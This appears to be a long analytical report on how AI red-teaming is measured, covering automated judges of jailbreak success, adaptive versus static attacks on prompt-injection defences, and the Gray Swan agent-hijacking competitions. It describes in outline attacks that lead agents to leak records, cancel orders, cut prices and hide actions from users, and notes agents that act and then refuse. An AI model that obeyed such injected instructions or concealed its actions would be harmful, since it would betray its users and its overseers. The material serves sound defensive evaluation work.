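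The default judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories. In one, attacks try to get the model to print test strings that antivirus programs and spam filters recognise. In another, they try to make it repeat text from its training data, and there the default judge was 88% accurate, against 79% for Grok-4.1. A rule that searches for an exact string works well for such attacks. Replacing 17 of the default judges with Grok-4.1 brought overall accuracy to 89.9%, slightly better than replacing all of them, which added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

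These accuracies measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which can also be wrong. Erez, the first author, labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of all replies, Grok-4.1's true accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 96%, and the default judges' from 65% to 79%. These ranges don't overlap, so Grok-4.1 was probably better overall.

The results for individual categories are less certain because the 200 replies came from 25 categories, an average of eight each. In "ANSI Escape", which tries to make a model print control codes for a computer terminal, GPT-5.2, the reference, wrongly counted three failed attacks as successes. This is one of the four categories where the default judge scored higher, by 89.3% to 89.0%, but that lead is too small to mean anything when the reference makes that many mistakes.

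### The "coin flip" study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. The researchers used five attack methods to send 100 HarmBench requests to four open models. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. When Llama 3.1 8B answered plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time, compared with 90% in Gao's test.

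Much of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the replies. People labelled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT trained specifically for scoring had already flagged as harmful. The researchers filtered them because one attack method made up to 10,000 tries per request and almost all of them failed. But the filter removed most of the plain refusals, which any decent judge gets right, and kept replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, which other judges might well get wrong too. The human raters found 1,437 of the 6,642 replies (22%) harmful, so by their standard more than three-quarters of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. (The study's text swaps the percentages and gives 78% as harmful.)

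Suppose a tester collects 10,000 replies. Every judge recognises 9,000 of them as refusals, and StrongREJECT flags the other 1,000, of which 220 are real successes. A second judge that does no better than a coin flip on those 1,000 is right on 95% of all replies. But it counts 110 real successes and 390 false ones, so it reports a success rate of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. The study's accuracy figures therefore describe judges' performance on the replies that matter most to the success rate, not on all replies.

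The study also can't show how many successes the judges miss overall, because nobody labelled the harmful replies that StrongREJECT judged harmless. A judge can score much better on a different sample. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-8B agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and in all five errors it marked a failed attack as a success. One of the four judges in the coin flip study was from the same family.

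The study's evidence on false positives is more useful, especially for attacks with many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five methods, randomly changes the characters in a request and keeps trying. The request counts as a success if the judge flags any reply, so each extra try adds another chance of a false positive. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a request that never truly succeeds has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 100 tries, and is almost certain to get one in 1,000.

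In one of the study's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. This correction may be too large when the judge flags several replies to the same request, because the attack succeeded if even one of them was flagged correctly.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request. If 22% of flags are correct and flags are independent, the chance that at least one is correct rises from 22% with one flag to 71% with five and 92% with ten. But flags on the same request often aren't independent. If the judge mistakes a fictional story for real instructions, ten versions of the story may get ten false flags. It is safer to have a person read the flagged replies and count the request only if at least one is a real success.

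### When several judges agree

Using several judges improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. In the coin flip study, averaging the judges' scores didn't clearly make them agree with human ratings, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. Erez and colleagues tried a majority vote of three language models, which was 88.1% accurate, slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

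High agreement between judges can also be close to meaningless. For *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) had three language models decide whether a small model had failed at tasks such as writing a summary in exactly three sentences. Each pair of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the tasks, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11. Kappa compares the observed agreement *P<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement *P<sub>e</sub>* that would arise by chance:

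$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

One judge called 97% of replies failures and another called 90% failures, so the two would have agreed about 87.3% of the time by giving verdicts at random at those rates. They actually agreed 86.7% of the time, which gives a kappa of −0.05.

Khandelwal reports 45 tasks in total, but these percentages fit only the 30 tasks of the pilot. On that reading, the three judges passed seven replies between them, and no two judges passed the same one. Their high agreement therefore does not show whether they could recognise a good reply. With so few passes, kappa is also very imprecise. A fair test of the judges would need more replies that people had marked as acceptable.

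### Checking a judge on the system under test

Judges' error rates vary by system and by attack, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring them separately for each. The automated judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard counts an attack as successful only if three scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, are all high enough. Compared with the final human labels, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of true successes.

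Those misses matter because the leaderboard counts "universal" jailbreaks, which must succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. At the average error rates, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count. In biology, the judge missed a third of true successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would be expected to score only 67%.

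The leaderboard lists no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, possibly in part because the judge misses some successful attacks. But it can't miss a third of every jailbreak's successes, because ten of an expert's attacks qualified as universal jailbreaks in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models. The judge did miss similar shares of the successful attacks on Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%). Its miss rate can't be calculated for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because their labelled samples contained no true successes. The top two models on the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, come from the same developers as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judge's errors probably can't account for the gap between the top two and the weakest models,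 since Grok 4.5 had 385 universal jailbreaks in the expert's set and the top two had none.

A tester can also estimate the true success rate by reading some flagged and some unflagged replies. Suppose the bank's scan produces 10,000 replies and the judge flags 300. Staff read 100 of the flagged replies, chosen at random, and find 60 real successes, which suggests about 180 among the 300. They also read 200 of the unflagged replies and find one success, which suggests about 49 among the other 9,700. The estimated success rate is therefore 2.3%, compared with the 3% that the judge flagged.

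Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies. One success in 200 is compatible with a rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%, so the judge may have missed anywhere from one success to 270. If the bank had checked only the flagged replies, as many testers would, it could not have estimated how many successes the judge had missed. Staff could narrow the range by reading more of the replies that the judge almost flagged, as long as they estimate the rate for that group separately.

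### Checking what the agent did

When the target is an AI agent, the tester can often check the outcome directly, as AgentDojo does. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated services, including versions of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Each of their 3,876 attack tasks comes with a program that inspects the simulated service after the attack.

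Such checks catch agents that refuse a request after carrying it out. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with toolkits from OpenAI and Google often did this. They suggest that these agents call several tools at once and so don't consider the consequences of each call.

Outcome checks work only for harms that change something in the system, such as an account balance. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, a person or an automated judge still has to assess the text. A tester can also check for the wrong outcome. In one of the attacks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform*, the agent first changes the user's emergency contact to the attacker and then sends a deposit to that contact. If the agent changed the contact and stopped there, a program that checked only for the payment would record a failed attack, even though the user's next payment to the emergency contact would go to the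 attacker.

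## What does a low success rate show when attackers can adapt?

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 attacks on its assistant and a perfect judge marks them all as failures. This shows only that these attacks, made with this much effort, didn't work. If staff had confirmed that even one attack extracted another customer's balance, the bank would know that the assistant has a weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the best a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

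Failed attacks are still worth something. How much depends on the chance *d* that the test would have found a weakness if there was one. If the bank thought beforehand that a weakness existed with probability *w*, then after a test with no successes the probability is

$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d) + (1-w)}.$$

If *w* is 50% and a test finds nothing, *w* falls only to 44% if the test can find a fifth of such weaknesses, but to 9% if it can find nine-tenths. Sending more prompts doesn't necessarily raise *d*. The bank would learn almost nothing from a thousand variations on a trick the developer has already blocked.

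### Static tests and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack changes in response to how the target and its defences behave, whereas the attacks in a static test are fixed. A test can be static even if a language model writes the prompts. Timm and colleagues class an automatic rewrite as static if the model doing the rewriting never receives the target's reply. By that definition, a scanner that writes its prompts from a description of the bank's assistant is running a static test, and one that uses each refusal to plan its next message is attacking adaptively.

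Security testers usually assume that the attacker also knows how the defence works. This principle comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents and assumes that the attacker may know every technical detail except secret credentials. A leaked design takes much longer to replace than a leaked password, which a company can change in minutes, and researchers publish many of these designs anyway.

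Keeping parts of a defence secret may also protect it less than its designers hope. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, relies partly on a prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know. When MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with full information.

The same thing happened earlier in image recognition, where researchers published defences against pictures altered to fool a classifier and others regularly broke those defences with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade earlier, because so many language-model tests reuse a fixed list of old prompts.

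### Twelve defences, tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences variously add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter its input, or rely on a secret check. In the original tests, attacks had success rates near zero against most of them. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work: an automated search, a language model trained by trial and error, a method that uses the target's internal workings, or people in an online competition. These attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

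The researchers also checked the successes by hand, which matters more for adaptive attacks than for static ones. An automated attacker keeps using whatever raises its score, so it may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to earn high scores by repeating a string many times.

The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo, the simulated environment for agents. The static test used one standard attack, while the search could use up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed with the defence in place.

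| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
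| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer could have added a filter that did nothing, run this test and truthfully reported a success rate of 0%. Anyone who tests a defence should therefore first show that the same attacks succeed without it.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Some attacks may have failed simply because the agent was getting less done.

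The researchers say that the prompting-based defences, such as Spotlighting, make agents no more robust, but the results for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit that. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than the choice of 80 scenarios would readily explain. However, the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs, so another run might give a smaller difference.

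The gap between the static and search columns also has two causes, because the search both adapted to the target and made many more attempts. Successful searches typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, so repetition alone could explain some of the increase. The study clearly shows that the original low rates were not evidence of security against a determined attacker, but it doesn't measure how much adaptation contributed to the increase.

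### Attacks developed for one model

An earlier US government experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. In January 2025, the institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

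The red teamers developed their attacks on a random sample of the tasks in a simulated office and measured the 81% on other tasks from the same office, so the increase can't come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in three other environments, for travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, which suggests that an attacker could prepare them without knowing much about the application.

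CAISI measured the effect of repetition separately. It gave the agent five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a hostile program. A single attempt at each attack succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts raised the rate to 80%. As in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, some attacks were evidently much harder than others, which limited the gain from repetition. The model is now old, so its rates are weak evidence about current models. But the experiment's design is still worth copying because it separates the effect of new attacks from the effect of extra attempts.

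He et al. compared static and adaptive attacks on seven agent defences in June 2026. They averaged the highest success rate against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40. A full run of the adaptive attacks would have cost too much, so the researchers selected cases that were vulnerable. That selection alone could produce such a gap. If no attack worked on half of the 420 cases, an overall static success rate of 21.7% would mean 43.4% on the other half, slightly more than the adaptive rate. A fair comparison would run the static attacks on the same 40 cases.

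The same paper introduces a new defence, RETA, and tests it against six adaptive attacks, with 40 cases per attack on each model. The attacks succeeded in seven of 240 trials on one model (2.92%) and nine of 240 on the other (3.75%). This result is more informative than a low success rate for static attacks, but RETA's designers ran the test themselves and used general-purpose attack procedures. Someone who set out to break RETA specifically might do much better, as Nasr and colleagues did with other defences whose designers had reported low rates.

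### Have automated attackers caught up with people?

In 2025, automated attackers were not as good as people. If they had been, testers could have run strong adaptive tests far more often. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the people in their competition on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of the combinations within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in each.

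That comparison favours people, since up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in about 75%, only about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the automated attacker was about as good as a strong individual, but the crowd found attacks that the search missed.

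By July 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model by trial and error to attack other models. The training rewarded the attacker for successful attacks, and the defending models for resisting them and finishing their own tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's comparable training runs for its recent main models.

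GPT-Red was then tested on scenarios from the 2025 Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human competitors' average success rate when it wrote a single attack. It did better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still and far outperformed the human competitors.

An average competitor is a lower standard than the best competitor or all of them together. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider. But when the goal is well defined and the target is known, the best automated attackers are probably now better than most people.

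A stronger attacker can also find weaknesses that a weaker one misses. Across ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. A tester who had only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the target was safe from the remaining attacks.

GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The low rate shows that the training worked against that attacker, and is weaker evidence about others. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, none of them worked on GPT-5.6. But on harder tests, which used kinds of attack and settings that OpenAI had kept out of the training, attacks succeeded between 11% and almost 50% of the time. OpenAI warns that scoring errors affect some of these tests, so some recorded successes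 may not be real. Even so, the replayed human attacks alone would make the model look much more secure than the harder tests do.

### Attackers with limited means

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors is not secure. But many real attackers won't try for that long. A customer who pastes a jailbreak from an internet forum into the bank's chat window is making a static attack, and a filter that stops it is useful. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

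Extra effort also tends to bring smaller returns. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) examined TAP, a method that refines a jailbreak step by step. Of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 used no refinement at all. A few low-effort attempts may be enough for an attacker who would accept any success, but a test that stopped after one step of TAP would have missed nearly half of TAP's successes.

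The bank could limit each customer to ten messages a day, but an attacker could still practise elsewhere. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Someone attacking the bank might likewise practise on a copy of the underlying model. Once a skilled person publishes a working attack, unskilled people can use it too.

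The bank should therefore choose which attacker to test against, and count that attacker's preparation as well as the messages that reach the assistant. Resistance to casual attackers may be enough if the assistant only answers questions about opening hours. But if it can send money, the bank has reason to assume that somebody will spend time preparing an attack.

### Comparing defences, and the use of static tests

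Adaptive tests are poor at ranking defences. Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates aren't necessarily comparable, since they used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences. If one defence fails 95% of the time and another 71%, the second may be stronger, or it may have faced a weaker attack.

Human attackers complicate comparisons further because they learn as they go. In the competition, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, but 43.7% succeeded when Spotlighting protected it. This is probably because different people took part or they brought better attacks to the protected version, rather than because Spotlighting made the model so much weaker.

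An attack's reported success rate also depends on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that one attack's reported rate of 80% may come from its best setting, while another's 50% may be close to its average. The paper recommends publishing results for all the settings tried. An attacker who can try every setting will care about the best one, but the spread of results shows how much skill or luck it takes to find it.

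One compromise is to develop strong attacks adaptively, then freeze them. For the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, Chen and colleagues refined each attack against a stand-in agent, then ran the finished attacks on every agent in the comparison. Even the most robust agent, Claude Code, was hijacked or misused in about a quarter of cases. Using the same attacks on every agent makes the comparison fairer, but each rate probably understates what an attacker could achieve by adapting to that agent. An agent that resembles the stand-in may also look worse than it should in the comparison. Building the platform and its tests took more than 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model fees, although other testers can now reuse them cheaply.

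Static tests are much cheaper to run than adaptive ones and easy to repeat, so Timm and colleagues used them for FAR.AI's leaderboard. They judged adaptive methods affordable for a handful of requests but far too expensive for the thousands of combinations they wanted to try. Their tests used different combinations of 67 known techniques, such as role play and encoding. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

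Those failures are informative even though the attacks were static. Finding 63 universal jailbreaks is enough to show that a model is vulnerable, so a more demanding test isn't needed to establish that. The test found none in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could do to them. Timm and colleagues therefore call their standard a minimum and say that passing it doesn't guarantee security.

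The results of a static test also depend on how skilfully it is designed. An experienced red teamer assembled another 500 combinations from the same techniques, without tailoring them to any one model. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rate per combination was about 12 times that of the random combinations for Grok and 26 times for Gemini.

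### Success as a function of effort

Much of the disagreement about how strong a test attacker should be would matter less if testers reported attack success rates at several levels of effort. A bank worried about casual attackers could look at the rate after a few queries, and one worried about organised crime could look at the rate after thousands.

Measuring the effort an attack takes can reveal progress that a success rate does not. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable, so a table that recorded only whether the experts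 succeeded would have shown no improvement.

The simplest measure of effort divides the average spent on each goal by the success rate. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\text{ASR}},$$

where *b̄* is the average effort per goal, including goals the attacker never reached. Suppose an attacker spends an average of 20 queries per goal on the bank's unprotected assistant and reaches 40% of the goals. Each success costs 50 queries. With a filter, the attacker spends 45 queries per goal and reaches 10%, so each success costs 450. *TRACE* would give the filter a robustness index of 9, because it made success nine times as expensive.

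The index depends on when the attacker gives up. A tester who allows more queries uses more of them on goals the attack never achieves, which can raise the cost per success for the same system. If no attack succeeds, the formula gives no finite cost. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives a successful attack less credit the more steps it took. But this also produces a single number, so a system that attackers break often but slowly can get the same score as one they break rarely but immediately. A graph of success against effort distinguishes the two systems.

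Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. For models where they found no universal jailbreak, the researchers could give only a minimum price. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none in 1,000 combinations means that fewer than about 0.3% work, so a random search would have to try at least about 330 on average. An expert with a new idea might pay less than the minimum, which applies only to random searches among the same techniques.

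Human effort can be priced as well. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, reports that seven experts spent 144 hours and about $20,000 on their attacks. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked, which comes to about $52 per success. This figure is not directly comparable with FAR.AI's $58 for Grok 4.5. The study counted an attack as a success if it worked on any one of several models, with or without the defence, whereas FAR.AI's price is for a jailbreak that works on most requests in a field.

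The number of queries can also understate an attacker's effort, because some attackers do most of their work beforehand. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that attackers trained by trial and error often need tens of thousands of queries before the test begins. If a report leaves out this training, an attack that takes five queries may appear to require little effort. How the attacker uses the queries also matters. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker who could learn from each reply succeeded more often than one making independent attempts.

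*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends separately counting the work of constructing an attack, and reporting the limit on replies, the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping. It also recommends keeping every prompt and reply in order, with the resources used up to each point. Anyone could then graph success against effort, or work out the success rate for a smaller budget, without repeating the test.

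A success rate that levels off with more attempts doesn't prove that attackers can't achieve the remaining goals. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries, yet people succeeded in all the cases where it failed. An old result can also stop being valid when attackers improve. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts. It also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. As with the earlier rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, stronger attacks may explain some or all of the difference.

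## What do organised human red-team exercises measure?

People still find attacks that automated searches miss, so the bank may also want human attackers to test its assistant. It would have to decide whom to recruit, what to pay them for and what counts as a success. Those choices affect how many successful attacks an exercise produces, even if the assistant stays the same.

### Building an exercise

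The bank would first write a scope, which lists what attackers should try to make the assistant do, such as reveal another customer's balance. Anything missing from the list will probably go untested. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found that practice varied widely. Some instructions just asked people to make the AI "behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Some never defined harm. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

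The bank also has to choose its attackers and decide what access to give them. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers could reach the model only through its standard API, while experts sometimes received a version without safety guardrails. A successful attack on that version doesn't show that a customer could break the finished product.

Incentives influence which attacks people try. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry trade body GSMA, ranks participants partly by success rate, which gives them a reason to stick to attacks they know. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest instead offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel. That should encourage new ideas, but probably also more failed attempts.

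Finally, the bank needs a rule for success, somebody to settle disputes, and a record of every attempt, including the failures.

### Experts, bounties and competitions

In an expert exercise, a few specialists work closely on one target. US and British government red teamers worked this way when they raised the attack success rate against an agent from 11% to 81%. Their result shows what skilled people could do to that agent, but a few specialists can cover only a limited range of attacks.

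A bounty pays for findings instead of time. The 2025 agent challenge included $25,800 in bounties, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. The first person to make a particular model fail on all of a wave's target behaviours earned $300. Because only the first person gets paid, others have little reason to confirm the finding. Bounty hunters also have no reason to report failed attempts, so a bounty programme usually can't produce a success rate.

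Public competitions attract many more people and usually record their failed attacks. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, for example, invited teams to attack the defences of a simulated email assistant. *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) distinguished it from Zero Day Quest, Microsoft's bounty event for real products, because the contest's target was simulated.

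### The 2025 agent challenge

The largest documented competition ran on the Gray Swan Arena from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, released in four weekly waves. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. Participants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in the data it read.

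For some scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and for others, three language models voted. Participants whose attacks failed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals could correct successes that the judges had missed, but participants had no reason to appeal against successes they hadn't earned. Zou and colleagues found several unearned successes by hand. One participant had to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade, and got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another had to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the higher price seemed fair.

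Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded. According to Gray Swan (2025), the top five people each broke 924 combinations of model and behaviour and were ranked by speed. 924 is 21 × 44, so they had probably broken every combination that counted towards the ranking. The scores therefore can't show which of the five was the most skilled, or how they would have done against harder targets.

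### The indirect prompt injection arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* describes the later competition, which tested only hidden instructions. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark an urgent message as read, so that the user would miss a deadline. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

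In most scenarios, two judges had to agree. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers ran a pilot wave with four scenarios, which they left out of the results, and two main waves with 37 scenarios.

| | 2025 agent challenge | Injection arena |
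|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in the pilot |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Overall success rate | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The two competitions tested different models, and an attack that the agent revealed to the user could count in 2025 but not in most of the later scenarios. The similar overall rates therefore don't mean that agents were about equally secure in both competitions.

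### "0.5%" and "every model was broken"

Attackers broke every model in the injection arena. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but the roughly 60 successes came from 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%).

"Every model was broken" means only that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. If one attempt in 4,000 works, a crowd making 12,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The statement therefore doesn't distinguish Opus 4.5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an attack success rate of 8.5% and failed in every scenario.

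Kaur (2026) makes the general point with probabilities in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose an exercise has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the exercise has a 90% chance of breaking either kind, its result gives no evidence of which kind the model is, and an exercise with a large crowd and weeks to spare is close to this case.

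The 0.5% rate also doesn't show how often agents would be hijacked in ordinary use. That depends on how many of the emails and web pages they read contain an attack, and most contain none. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes even this rate as a serious risk, because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. The participants also had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked providers to turn off their extra filters.

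For these reasons, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* calls its rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong, because the rates also include every failed experiment. When the organisers reran attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. A criminal who already has one of these attacks may succeed about half the time in the matching scenario, rather than once in 200 attempts.

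The 0.5% may also leave out some successes, because the organisers counted every attempt as a failure if the participant didn't submit it for judging. Someone who had already succeeded in a scenario may not have bothered to submit another attack that worked.

The 2025 challenge produced an even wider range of figures. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, one of the organisers gave both a "100% success rate", meaning that every model failed in every scenario, and a rate of one violation in 25 chats. Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. No model in Gray Swan's results has a rate above 6.5%, so the 12.7% must count or weight the attempts differently. It may give each scenario equal weight, regardless of how many attempts people made on it.

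### Why these rates rank models only weakly

Competitors choose their own targets, move on when they succeed and reuse whatever works. Each of these habits can change the success rate of attacks on a model even if the model stays the same. In a controlled comparison, the same people would make the same number of attempts on every model, in random order.

In the 2025 challenge, a participant could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour. If an expert succeeds on half of their attempts and a beginner on one in 50, and both stop at their first success, together they will make an average of 52 attempts for two successes, a success rate of 3.8%. If a second, equally vulnerable model attracts only the expert, its success rate will be about 50%.

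Reusing attacks affects the measured success rate as much as participants' skill does. A participant might need 50 attempts to find an attack that works on one model, then use it successfully on another at the first try. The attack success rates would be 2% and 100%, even if the two models were equally vulnerable. This is a particular problem for models added late. OpenAI's o3 was added near the end of the 2025 challenge and received 13,958 attempts, compared with 118,905 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's rate.

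The organisers of the injection arena tried to reduce such effects. They hid the models' names behind random aliases and effectively randomised which model each participant saw first. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. Differences between attackers alone seem unlikely to explain the 17-fold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

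Smaller gaps between models are less reliable, partly because the models didn't all run under the same conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, with an attack success rate of 1.3%, could reason before acting, while Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0%, could not. Three models couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios, which raised its overall rate considerably.

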